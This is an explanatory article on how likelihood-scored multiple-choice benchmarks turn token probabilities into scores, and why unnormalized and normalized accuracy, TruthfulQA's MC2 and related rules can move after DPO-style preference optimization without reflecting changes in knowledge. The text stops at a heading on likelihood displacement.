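# Why likelihood-scored benchmarks can mislead after preference optimization

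## How a multiple-choice score is computed from probabilities, and what preference optimization trains

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. To produce sentences, software picks a next piece according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). One common step of post-training is preference optimization. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, marks the better one in each pair, and trains the model to favour responses like those. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

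Developers run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, to find out whether preference optimization helped or harmed a model. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. Much of the software that runs these exams computes the probability the model gives each listed option and counts the question as correct if the right option is the most probable. A test scored this way, without the model writing an answer, is a likelihood-scored benchmark. In a generation-scored benchmark, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. Preference optimization directly adjusts the probabilities of responses, so it can change either the likelihood score or the written answers without changing the other.

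### From next-token probabilities to a score for an answer

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Take a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_m$. The model supplies a probability for each token given everything before it, and the probability of the whole continuation is the product:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

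Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so evaluators take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This sum is the log-probability of $y$, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never above zero, and a drop of one nat means the text is about 2.7 times less probable.

For an example, take a question from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions, which Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, use to explain the formats. It asks what Earth's core is primarily composed of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Suppose a model gives these probabilities right after the word "Answer:" (the numbers are invented):

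| Option | Token probabilities | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.02 × 0.90 | 0.018 | −3.91 − 0.11 = −4.02 |
| iron | 0.20 | 0.200 | −1.61 |
| magma | 0.06 | 0.060 | −2.81 |
| quartz | 0.005 | 0.005 | −5.30 |

Iron has the highest log-probability, so the model gets the point. But the four probabilities add up to only 0.283. Each is the probability that the model's output *begins* with that word. The remaining 0.717, which is not counted in the score, belongs to outputs that begin some other way, such as "The core is mostly iron" or "Mainly iron and nickel".

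*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, scores a multiple-choice option. The harness appends the option to the prompt and runs the model once over the combined text, which produces a probability distribution for the token at each position. It then looks up the probability of each token in the option and adds the logarithms of these probabilities. Four options need at most four runs. If every option is a single token, one run is enough, because the distribution after the prompt contains all four probabilities. The harness does not sample any tokens from the model during this process.

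### Three ways to ask the same question

With full-text options (the cloze format), the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the log-probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as continuations. Because the prompt does not list the options, the format cannot properly handle one like "none of the above", as Gu and colleagues point out. With letter options, the prompt lists the four answers, labeled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four letters. For a written answer, the prompt can include the same list, but the model generates text, and a program has to find the chosen answer in it.

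A freshly pretrained model continues text and has not yet been trained to answer questions, so it may well follow a question with another question. Lambert says in *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training that option scoring became standard for pretrained models because they could not always answer in a clean format. Evaluators also put *n* solved examples before the question (an *n*-shot prompt), so that the model can continue the pattern by giving an answer. Biderman and colleagues add a reason that applies to capable models too. The same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising equivalent wordings are language models, which are also what is being tested. A fixed list of options avoids this problem.

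Even picking a letter is a skill that models acquire late. Gu and colleagues ran 15 pretrained models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, in both option formats. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters and clearly above chance with full text. At the other end, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with full text. Gu and colleagues also tested one model, OLMo-7B-0424, throughout its pretraining on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training and then overtook its full-text score. Biderman and colleagues found a similar reversal between models on ARC-Challenge. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with full text and 26.6% with letters, while Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with full text and 72.4% with letters. So a likelihood score can change because the model handles the format better or worse, even if its knowledge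 of science stays the same.

*What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, shows how much a score can depend on this choice. It compares three programs for measuring MMLU. The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, a suite from Stanford, checks whether the token the model would produce next is the right letter. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488 on these programs, in that order. Falcon-40B scored 0.558, 0.571 and 0.527, which puts it behind LLaMA-65B on the first two and ahead on the third.

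The same post includes a made-up example in which the most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not a permitted answer. The original code still marks the question correct because the right letter is the most likely of the four, while HELM marks it wrong. For LLaMA-65B the two methods agree almost perfectly, presumably because the five solved examples in the prompt made a bare letter the obvious continuation. That result comes from a pretrained model with a particular prompt, and training that changes how a model begins its answers could make the two methods disagree.

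### How the Open LLM Leaderboard scored its six tasks

Papers on preference optimization have often reported scores on the six tasks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking whose first version ran from 2023 to 2024. Five of the six tasks are scored by likelihood. Lambert writes that evaluations of post-trained models generally moved to written answers in about 2024, but the older tasks remain in use. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) evaluates its models on all six.

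| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | What the program scores | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 | full text of each option | normalized accuracy |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 10 | full text of each continuation | normalized accuracy |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 5 | the letters A to D | unnormalized accuracy |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 0, plus 6 fixed question-and-answer pairs | full text of true and false answers | share of probability on the true answers |
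| WinoGrande (which of two words fills a blank) | 5 | the text after the blank | unnormalized accuracy |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | a solution that the model writes | accuracy of the final answer |

Unnormalized accuracy treats the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's answer, while normalized accuracy first divides each total by the option's length in bytes. In *acc or acc_norm?*, a thread paopao0226 started on the leaderboard's forum, a maintainer listed the metric used for each benchmark: normalized accuracy for ARC and HellaSwag, unnormalized accuracy for MMLU, and "mc2" for TruthfulQA. The MMLU metric had just changed from normalized accuracy. Hugging Face had also announced that it would replace the harness's old whole-answer scoring for MMLU with a version close to the original letter comparison, so MMLU scores from before and after the switch are not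 comparable.

The TruthfulQA measure differs in kind from the others, since no option has to win. The program adds up the probabilities of all the true reference answers and divides by the total for true and false answers together:

$$\text{mc2}=\frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}}P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}}P(a\mid x)+\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{false}}P(a\mid x)}$$

This score changes a little whenever the answers' relative probabilities change, so a model can gain several points even if the top-ranked answer to every question stays the same.

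WinoGrande is also unusual because the harness scores the words after the blank. For "The cup would not fit in the box because the ___ was too small", it fills the blank with "cup" and then with "box", and compares how probable the model makes "was too small" after each. The evidence that WinoGrande uses unnormalized accuracy is indirect and comes from the code in Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard's *update result format*, adapted from Hugging Face's own, which lists that metric. Dividing by length would not change which filling wins, though, because the scored words are the same for both, as Gu and colleagues note.

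WinoGrande and GSM8K joined the leaderboard late, in an update announced in Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023). GSM8K is scored on the text a model generates. *OpenLLM-Ro* (2024), which covers Romanian versions of the tests, contrasts it with the other five as the task in which the model must generate the solution. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the leaderboard's GSM8K stopped generation at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models and left some at zero. The fall 2023 update also added a second generation-scored test, DROP, which asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and stayed on the leaderboard for only a few weeks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP explains that generation stopped at the first full stop, so an answer such as 12.25 was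 cut to 12. Scoring generated answers therefore introduces its own measurement errors, and these fall hardest on models that write at length.

Whether a benchmark uses a chat template also matters for models after preference optimization. Developers usually train a chat model with a template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Hugging Face added support for these templates only in the second version of the leaderboard, in 2024. The first version scored chat models on plain text, a format quite different from the one used in their preference training.

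### What preference optimization trains

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of each response given its prompt. The training loss, the number that training minimizes, is the negative of that log-probability, so a response becomes more probable when its loss falls.

Preference optimization uses triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. It trains one copy of the SFT model and measures every change against a second, frozen copy, called the reference model. DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) assumes that every response has a hidden quality score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

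The developer wants a model whose responses earn high rewards on average and which stays close to the reference model. A constant $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving away (strictly, the price per nat of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

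The symbol $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that the best model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the annotator's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and the DPO loss follows:

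$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-\Delta_l]\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_D$ denotes the average over the set $D$ of preference pairs. $\Delta_w$ is the preferred response's log-probability under the trainable model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. Writing out the inner bracket and regrouping its terms makes the structure plainer:

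$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The loss depends on the current gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, minus the same gap in the reference model. The reference gap is fixed for each pair, so the loss constrains only the difference between the two current log-probabilities. Both can rise or fall by the same amount without changing the loss.

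Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 nats and the rejected one −42, and let $\beta=0.1$. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss on this pair is $\log 2\approx0.69$. If one training run ends at −35 and −57, the gap has grown from 2 to 22 and the loss has fallen to about 0.13. If another run ends at −60 and −82, the gap and loss are the same, although the preferred response is now nearly 500 million times less probable than it was before training. The SFT loss would heavily penalize that drop. The reference model doesn't prevent it here, because the loss uses the reference model only to set the starting gap.

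DPO is closely related to SimPO and to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) with the PPO algorithm. RLHF with PPO trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs, samples responses from the language model, and reinforces those with high rewards while penalising drift from the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model and trains the language model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin.

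Preference optimization was still in use in late 2025, when the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. The institute's report describes post-training in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. For the DPO stage of its reasoning model, the institute took preferred responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. These pairs are long worked responses, whereas a likelihood-scored benchmark compares single words and letters. Training on the pairs can change the probabilities of those words and letters only as a side effect, because the same parameters set the probabilities of every text.

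If preference optimization teaches the model to answer the question about Earth's core in whole sentences, the probability of "iron" right after "Answer:" might fall from 0.20 to 0.002. If the probabilities of the other three options fall by the same factor, the score stays the same, though the model now writes something different. But if the probability of "magma" falls only to 0.003, the benchmark marks the answer wrong, even though nearly every answer a user sees reads "Earth's core consists mainly of iron". Preference optimization moves probability among all possible strings, and users see text sampled from all of them, but the benchmark compares only a few fixed strings. The question is when that comparison still predicts what users will read.

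## Unnormalized and normalized accuracy: what each rewards and why they diverge

A likelihood score reflects only some of the changes that training makes to the options' probabilities. The scoring rule, the formula that turns log-probabilities into a choice, determines which ones. The two most common rules, unnormalized accuracy (acc) and normalized accuracy (acc_norm), respond to different changes, so a training run can change one score without changing the other.

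### Four ways to score an option

Let option $i$ be a text $y_i$ with $m_i$ tokens and $b_i$ bytes, and let $S_i=\log P(y_i\mid x)$ be its total log-probability after the prompt $x$. EleutherAI, in a blog post on multiple-choice scoring, lists four scores by which an evaluator can rank the options:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total:}\quad & S_i\\
\text{per token:}\quad & S_i/m_i\\
\text{per byte:}\quad & S_i/b_i\\
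\text{minus unconditional:}\quad & S_i-\log P(y_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Unnormalized accuracy uses the probability of each answer option's full text. Each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below one, so long options tend to score low even when they are right.

Dividing by the number of tokens is an obvious remedy, which OpenAI used for most GPT-3 tasks in 2020, but it makes the score depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give "photosynthesis" a log-probability of −6 nats. If one tokenizer keeps the word whole and the other splits it into three tokens, the per-token scores are −6 and −2, even though both models assign the word the same probability. For that reason, EleutherAI leaves this score out of its evaluation harness and divides by a length measured from the text itself.

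Sources differ on which length acc_norm divides by. EleutherAI's post describes it as a score per byte. The code in *Metrics*, the current documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, divides by the number of characters and has a separate metric, acc_bytes, for bytes. In plain English text, each character takes one byte, so the two metrics agree. An accented letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so the metrics can rank options differently when some options contain more of these characters than others. The examples below are in plain English, so "per byte" covers both.

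Another correction subtracts the option's unconditional log-probability. $P(y_i)$ is the probability the model gives the option without the question, so the score measures how much the question raises that probability. In logarithms, this is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of question and option. In the earlier question about Earth's core, "iron" had −1.61 nats and "quartz" −5.30. If their unconditional values were −9 and −13, the question would have raised "iron" by 7.39 nats and "quartz" by 7.70. Quartz would win, although the model is 40 times more likely to begin its answer with "iron". The rule also requires an extra run of the model to get the unconditional value. GPT-3's developers applied it to ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, and EleutherAI remarks that they justified choosing these benchmarks only by the better results. The harness offers it as acc_mutual_info.

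### An option counts as the opening of an answer

A model ends its output with a special end token, which lm-evaluation-harness normally leaves out of the score. The harness's documentation defines the quantity it requests from a model as the log-probability of the continuation given the context, with nothing after the continuation. The code of a wrapper by daniellepintz (2024), written to connect another language model implementation to the harness, shows this calculation. It tokenizes the text without the end token, so the total does not depend on what the model would write after the option.

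When one option is the beginning of another, the longer option can never beat the shorter one under acc, as long as the software splits the shared part into the same tokens. This is because every output that begins with the longer option also begins with the shorter one. Suppose the options include "iron" and "iron and nickel", and the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.20 and continues with "and nickel" 70% of the time. The longer option then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.

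Including the end token would measure the probability that the model writes the option and then stops. If the model stops after "iron" 10% of the time and after "iron and nickel" 80% of the time, the probabilities become 0.02 and 0.112, so the longer option scores higher. Training that makes a model write more after a short answer changes these stopping probabilities, but the harness's score for "iron" stays the same as long as the model is equally likely to begin with that word.

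### The changes that leave each score alone

Suppose training changes each option's total from $S_i$ to $S_i+\delta_i$. Under acc, the lead of option $i$ over option $j$ becomes

$$(S_i-S_j)+(\delta_i-\delta_j)$$

and under acc_norm it becomes

$$\left(\frac{S_i}{b_i}-\frac{S_j}{b_j}\right)+\left(\frac{\delta_i}{b_i}-\frac{\delta_j}{b_j}\right)$$

Two simple patterns of change affect acc and acc_norm differently. In the first, every option's log-likelihood changes by the same number of nats, $\delta_i=c$. This is roughly what would happen if a model learned to open with a phrase such as "The answer is" and so became less likely to start with any of the options. The constant cancels when two options are compared under acc, but under acc_norm a term $c\,(1/b_i-1/b_j)$ remains. When $c$ is negative, this term counts against the shorter option because its loss is spread over fewer bytes.

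In the other pattern, every byte's log-likelihood changes by the same amount $u$, so $\delta_i=u\,b_i$. The change cancels under acc_norm because each option's score moves by $u$. Under acc, the gap between options $i$ and $j$ shifts by $u\,(b_i-b_j)$, which favours the longer option if $u$ is positive and the shorter one if $u$ is negative.

| Score | Change that cannot alter the ranking | Who gains from the other pattern |
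|---|---|---|
| total (acc) | the same $c$ for every option | longer options when $u>0$, shorter ones when $u<0$ |
| per byte (acc_norm) | the same $u$ for every byte | longer options when $c<0$, shorter ones when $c>0$ |
| minus unconditional | the same $c$ for every option, or any change that is equally large without the question | depends on how far the change also occurs without the question |

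Per-token scores behave like per-byte scores, with a shift of $u$ per token in place of $u$ per byte.

Two invented questions show how unnormalized and normalized accuracy diverge. The first asks what helps to keep Earth's interior hot. The correct option is "decay of unstable nuclei" (24 bytes) and the wrong one is "sunlight" (8 bytes). Training raises the log-likelihood of both options by 0.25 nats per byte. The second asks what makes up most of Earth's atmosphere. The correct option is "nitrogen" (8 bytes) and the wrong one is "carbon dioxide and water" (24 bytes). Training lowers the total log-likelihood of both options by 9 nats.

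| Option | Bytes | Total before | Per byte before | Total after | Per byte after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decay of unstable nuclei (correct) | 24 | −15 | −0.625 | −9 | −0.375 |
| sunlight (wrong) | 8 | −12 | −1.500 | −10 | −1.250 |
| nitrogen (correct) | 8 | −4 | −0.500 | −13 | −1.625 |
| carbon dioxide and water (wrong) | 24 | −18 | −0.750 | −27 | −1.125 |

On the heat question, acc marks the model wrong before training and right afterwards. The correct option starts 3 nats behind and is 16 bytes longer, so acc flips as soon as the gain per byte exceeds

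$$u^*=\frac{S_{\text{wrong}}-S_{\text{correct}}}{b_{\text{correct}}-b_{\text{wrong}}}=\frac{3}{16}=0.1875$$

Acc_norm marks the model right both times, and the lead is 0.875 nats per byte before and after.

The opposite happens on the atmosphere question. "Nitrogen" keeps its lead of 14 nats, so the model's answer stays correct under acc, but it changes from correct to incorrect under acc_norm. The change occurs when the common loss $L$ passes 3 nats, the point at which the two per-byte scores are equal, $(-4-L)/8=(-18-L)/24$. A loss of 3 nats reduces each answer's probability by a factor of about 20, and it can have causes unrelated to chemistry.

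Only one of the two flips reflects a change in which answer the model is more likely to write. On the atmosphere question, "nitrogen" is about 1.2 million times as probable as its rival both before and after training, yet acc_norm now marks an error. On the heat question, the wrong answer was 20 times as probable as the right one before training, and the right one is now 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. But this gain came from length alone, and the same training would have produced an error on a question with a long wrong option. Even after the improvement, only about one in 8,000 of the model's answers to the heat question begins with "decay of unstable nuclei".

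If either change is large enough, the selected option depends only on the options' lengths. As the common loss grows, the longest option eventually scores highest under acc_norm on every question. Under acc, the longest option eventually scores highest as $u$ rises, and the shortest does as $u$ falls. If the correct answer were the longest option in 30% of a benchmark's questions, a growing common loss would move normalized accuracy towards 30%, however much the model knew.

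The problem disappears with letter options, because A, B, C and D all have the same length. A shift of $c$ per option or $u$ per byte then adds the same amount to every option's score, so neither changes the ranking under either rule. acc and acc_norm can therefore disagree only in full-text formats, such as those of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Preference optimization can still change a letter score, but only if it changes the letters' log-likelihoods relative to each other.

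Real training is unlikely to produce either pattern in pure form. A more realistic description is $\delta_i=c+u\,b_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for option $i$, including any change in how well the model answers. Evaluators are usually interested in $\varepsilon_i$. Acc removes the effect of $c$ but leaves that of $u\,b_i$, while acc_norm removes the effect of $u\,b_i$ but leaves that of $c$. Finding out why preference optimization would produce such shifts, and how large they are, requires measuring the probabilities of short and long answers.

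Other metrics in the harness respond to a common loss. The metric logprob is the average log-probability of the correct option, so on the atmosphere question it would fall by 9 nats. The metric exact_match_mc gives a point only if the model would produce the correct option by taking the most probable token at every step. It can therefore fall when the model switches to a different opening, even if the correct option still scores higher than the other listed options.

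### Why accuracy moves only through close questions

For each question, let the margin $M$ be the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options. Accuracy is the share of questions with $M>0$, however large $M$ is, so training changes accuracy only by moving margins across zero. Accuracy can stay unchanged even when every log-probability shifts a lot, and it can move by several points after a small shift if many questions are close to a tie.

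Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-option questions, the correct and wrong options always differ in length by 16 bytes, and training again adds 0.25 nats per byte. Every margin under acc moves by 4 nats, up if the correct option is longer and down if it is shorter. A wrong answer becomes right only if the correct option is longer and was behind by less than 4 nats. Suppose this happens on 50 questions. A right answer becomes wrong only if the correct option is shorter and was ahead by less than 4 nats. Suppose this happens on 35 questions. Accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but the model's answer has changed on 85 questions. The other 915 answers are the same as before, although their margins also moved by 4 nats.

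If both groups had contained 50 questions, accuracy would have stayed the same even though 100 answers changed. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that training left the ranking of the options unchanged. The size of a change in accuracy is also weak evidence of the size of the shift behind it, because the same $u$ has no effect on a benchmark where correct and wrong options have equal lengths, but a large effect on one where correct answers are systematically longer and the model was close to choosing them.

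With four options, the same reasoning applies to the correct option and each of the three incorrect ones. The correct option must score higher than all three, and a shift can move even the option previously ranked third or fourth above it.

### TruthfulQA's MC2 changes without a change of order

With one true and one false answer, the formula for MC2, the leaderboard's TruthfulQA measure, reduces to

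$$\text{mc2}=\frac{e^{S_{\text{true}}}}{e^{S_{\text{true}}}+e^{S_{\text{false}}}}=\sigma(S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{false}})$$

Adding a constant to every log-probability leaves MC2 unchanged, as it does acc, but changing the gap between answers changes MC2. If the true answer scores −10 nats and the false one −9, MC2 is 0.27. Halving both log-probabilities, to −5 and −4.5, raises MC2 to 0.38 because the gap shrinks from 1 nat to 0.5. The false answer is still ahead, and acc and acc_norm would both return the same choice as before, since multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot reorder them.

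If the true answer had been ahead, at −9 against −10, the same halving would have lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.62. Shrinking the gaps moves each question's score towards the fraction of listed answers that are true, which is the score it would have if all the answers were equally probable. With three true and four false answers, that fraction is 0.43. A model that starts at 0.30 on such a question can gain up to 13 points just by spreading probability more evenly across the listed answers. This makes a rise in MC2 hard to interpret as a rise in truthfulness, particularly for a model that starts with a low score.

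Like acc, MC2 has a length problem, because it adds up the total probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a 40-byte true answer has a log-probability of −30 nats and a 20-byte false one has −29. A gain of 0.05 nats per byte brings both to −28 and raises MC2 from 0.27 to 0.50. Having several true reference answers does not help much, because the most probable one dominates the sum. A second true answer 6 nats below the first increases the sum by only a quarter of one percent. Close questions also matter most for MC2, although its score changes smoothly instead of jumping when the true answer overtakes the false one. One extra nat for the true answer raises MC2 by 23 points when that answer trails by 1 nat, and by less than a tenth of a point when it trails by 8.

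### What studies of length bias have found

Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing the total log-likelihood by length frequently over-corrects for the penalty on long options, giving them an unfair advantage instead. The paper, accepted at ICML, relates the bias of unnormalized and normalized accuracy to the distribution of answer lengths in a benchmark, and sets out when each is appropriate.

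Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, describe a mechanism that would produce over-correction. The first token of an answer is often much less probable than later ones, which can be easy to guess once the answer has started. They had Llama 3.1 8B sort Yahoo questions into topics without any solved examples. With total scores, the model picked short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. With per-token scores, it picked "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &" and so raises the label's average.

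A simple model shows both biases. Suppose that all options fit the question equally well, and that starting an answer lowers its log-likelihood by $a$ nats and each byte lowers it by another $k$. An option of $b$ bytes then has a total of $S=-(a+kb)$, which falls with length. Its per-byte score is $-k-a/b$, which rises with length because the starting penalty is spread over more bytes. With $a=4$ and $k=0.25$, an 8-byte option has a total of −6 and a 24-byte option has −10, so acc picks the shorter one. Their per-byte scores are −0.75 and −0.42, so acc_norm picks the longer one. Length alone determines both choices. Acc would be neutral to length only if $k=0$, and acc_norm only if $a=0$.

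In the same model, if training lowers every option's log-likelihood by $c$ nats, the fixed term $a$ rises, which strengthens acc_norm's existing bias towards long options. If training raises log-likelihood by $u$ nats per byte, the per-byte term $k$ falls, which weakens acc's bias towards short options. A preference-optimized model can therefore have a different length bias from its reference model, and comparing the two under one scoring rule mixes that difference with any difference in knowledge.

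Oostermeijer proposes a replacement called Bayesian accuracy. The evaluator sets a prior, stating in advance how probable answers of each length are, and computes each option's probability from that prior and the model's log-probabilities. This is meant to remove linear effects of length, meaning a penalty that grows in proportion to length, like $kb$ above. The method needs no extra runs of the model. Oostermeijer reports less length bias than under acc or acc_norm, across benchmarks and numbers of solved examples in the prompt. This is promising for comparisons before and after training, since any rule that estimates the penalty and adds it back to the total, rather than dividing, should be insensitive to both shifts. But a comparison with the reference model needs a rule that stays stable when training changes the penalty itself, and low bias on a set of benchmarks doesn't establish that.

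Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest another correction, normalized contextual calibration. They take the per-token score and subtract a baseline, the score the same option gets when the question is replaced by something empty. They average the baseline over five inputs, among them an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". They also tested the total minus such a baseline, which is close to the unconditional rule of GPT-3's developers. On three multiple-choice benchmarks with full-text options, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows (macro-F1, a relative of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100):

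| Score | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | 24.8 | 55.7 | 51.3 |
| per token | 32.8 | 57.3 | 51.6 |
| total minus baseline | 33.2 | 34.7 | 22.8 |
| per token minus baseline | 37.9 | 58.4 | 59.3 |

The model is the same in every row. How much the scoring rule matters depends heavily on the benchmark. Across the five models in the study, switching from total to per-token scores added between 6.0 and 10.5 points on OpenBookQA, but changed scores on the other two benchmarks by between −1.6 and +1.9 points.

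The total minus baseline scores higher than the plain total on OpenBookQA, one of the tasks for which GPT-3's developers chose the unconditional rule, but less than half as high on QASC. All five models show the same split. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this score's failures on their classification tasks to its baseline, which is high for short labels and very low for long ones, so subtracting it penalizes short labels too heavily. Their own method did best on average for every model but scored below simpler rules in some cases. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 33.7 on OpenBookQA with per-token scores and 32.1 with the calibrated ones.

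An option's score also depends on how predictable its wording is, not only on its length. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, replaced one wrong option in each question with a text that no human would choose. For total scores they used "Hello, everyone." On HellaSwag, whose options are full continuations of a scene, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored the greeting highest in 93.19% of questions under acc, and accuracy fell by 54 points. For normalized scores they needed a different text, a longer piece of stock welcome speech that thanks the audience and announces the next steps of a project. On ARC-Challenge it accounted for 41.30% of predictions under acc_norm, and accuracy fell by 18 points. Because of how each score is calculated, the total is vulnerable to a short common phrase and the average to a long predictable one.

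Cho and colleagues also measured how often ordinary options decide the outcome in this way. For each question, they split the highest-scoring option's lead over the runner-up into the part that remains when the question is blank and the part that the question adds. They call a prediction choice-sensitive if the first part is larger. With full-text options, roughly 50 to 60% of predictions were choice-sensitive, compared with 20 to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Dividing by length did not reduce the share, and it increased the share on ARC-Challenge with full-text options. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU with full-text options and acc, 52% of predictions were choice-sensitive. About two thirds of those were wrong, compared with about 41% of the rest.

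In the comparison between pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models, the instruction-tuned version was less choice-sensitive in all but one case. Post-training had thus changed how much the options' own wording influenced the result. The benchmark therefore does not measure quite the same thing in a pretrained model and its tuned successor, even when the questions, options and scoring rule are identical. Since instruction tuning can involve several kinds of training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference optimization.

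The remedy that Cho and colleagues propose measures how far the question moves each option, relative to how improbable the option was without it. With $S_i^0$ for the log-probability when the question is blank, the score is

$$\text{NPSQ}_i=\frac{S_i-S_i^0}{-S_i^0}=1-\frac{S_i}{S_i^0}$$

Under this rule, fewer than 0.17% of predictions went to either greeting in the full-text format. The second form of the formula shows why. It divides the total by the option's own log-probability without the question, instead of by its length, so a stock phrase gets no credit for being easy to predict. However, the rule does not protect against a loss shared by all the options. In the atmosphere question, suppose that "nitrogen" has a log-probability of −10 nats without the question and "carbon dioxide and water" has −30. The scores start at 0.6 and 0.4, so the correct answer wins. If training lowers both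 options' log-probabilities by 9 nats when the question is present but leaves them unchanged without it, the scores become −0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong answer wins.

All of these results come from scoring the text of the options. When the options are listed in the prompt, the length bias can favor longer options instead. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) found this with vision-language models in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answer options for photographs of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and food, so that the correct description was sometimes shorter and sometimes longer than the wrong ones. On birds, with the species' names left out of the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.9% when all the options were long, 26.6% when only the correct one was short, and 93.4% when only the correct one was long. A model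 that reads all the options before answering seems to treat detail as a sign of correctness, which can produce a length bias even without summing log-probabilities.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then applied two standard corrections, PMI and length normalization, to the same model. On the bird questions, PMI raised accuracy from 26.6% to 46.5% when the correct option was the shorter one and lowered it from 93.4% to 74.5% when it was the longer one. With length normalization, the corresponding accuracies were 41.9% and 85.8%. Accuracy averaged over the two conditions changed little. Across the four sets of bird and dog questions, the change ranged from −1.95 to +0.5 points with PMI and from +0.8 to +4.65 points with length normalization.

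The result for length normalization is puzzling, because dividing a negative log-probability by a larger length brings it closer to zero, which should favour the longer option. The direction they report must depend on another detail of how they computed the scores, so it would be unwise to assume the same direction for text benchmarks. The trade-off itself is more plausible, since neither correction uses any information about whether the longer option is right. The effect of such a correction on a benchmark's overall score therefore depends on how many of its correct answers are longer than the alternatives, and how close the options' scores were on those questions.

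## Likelihood displacement: where the probability goes

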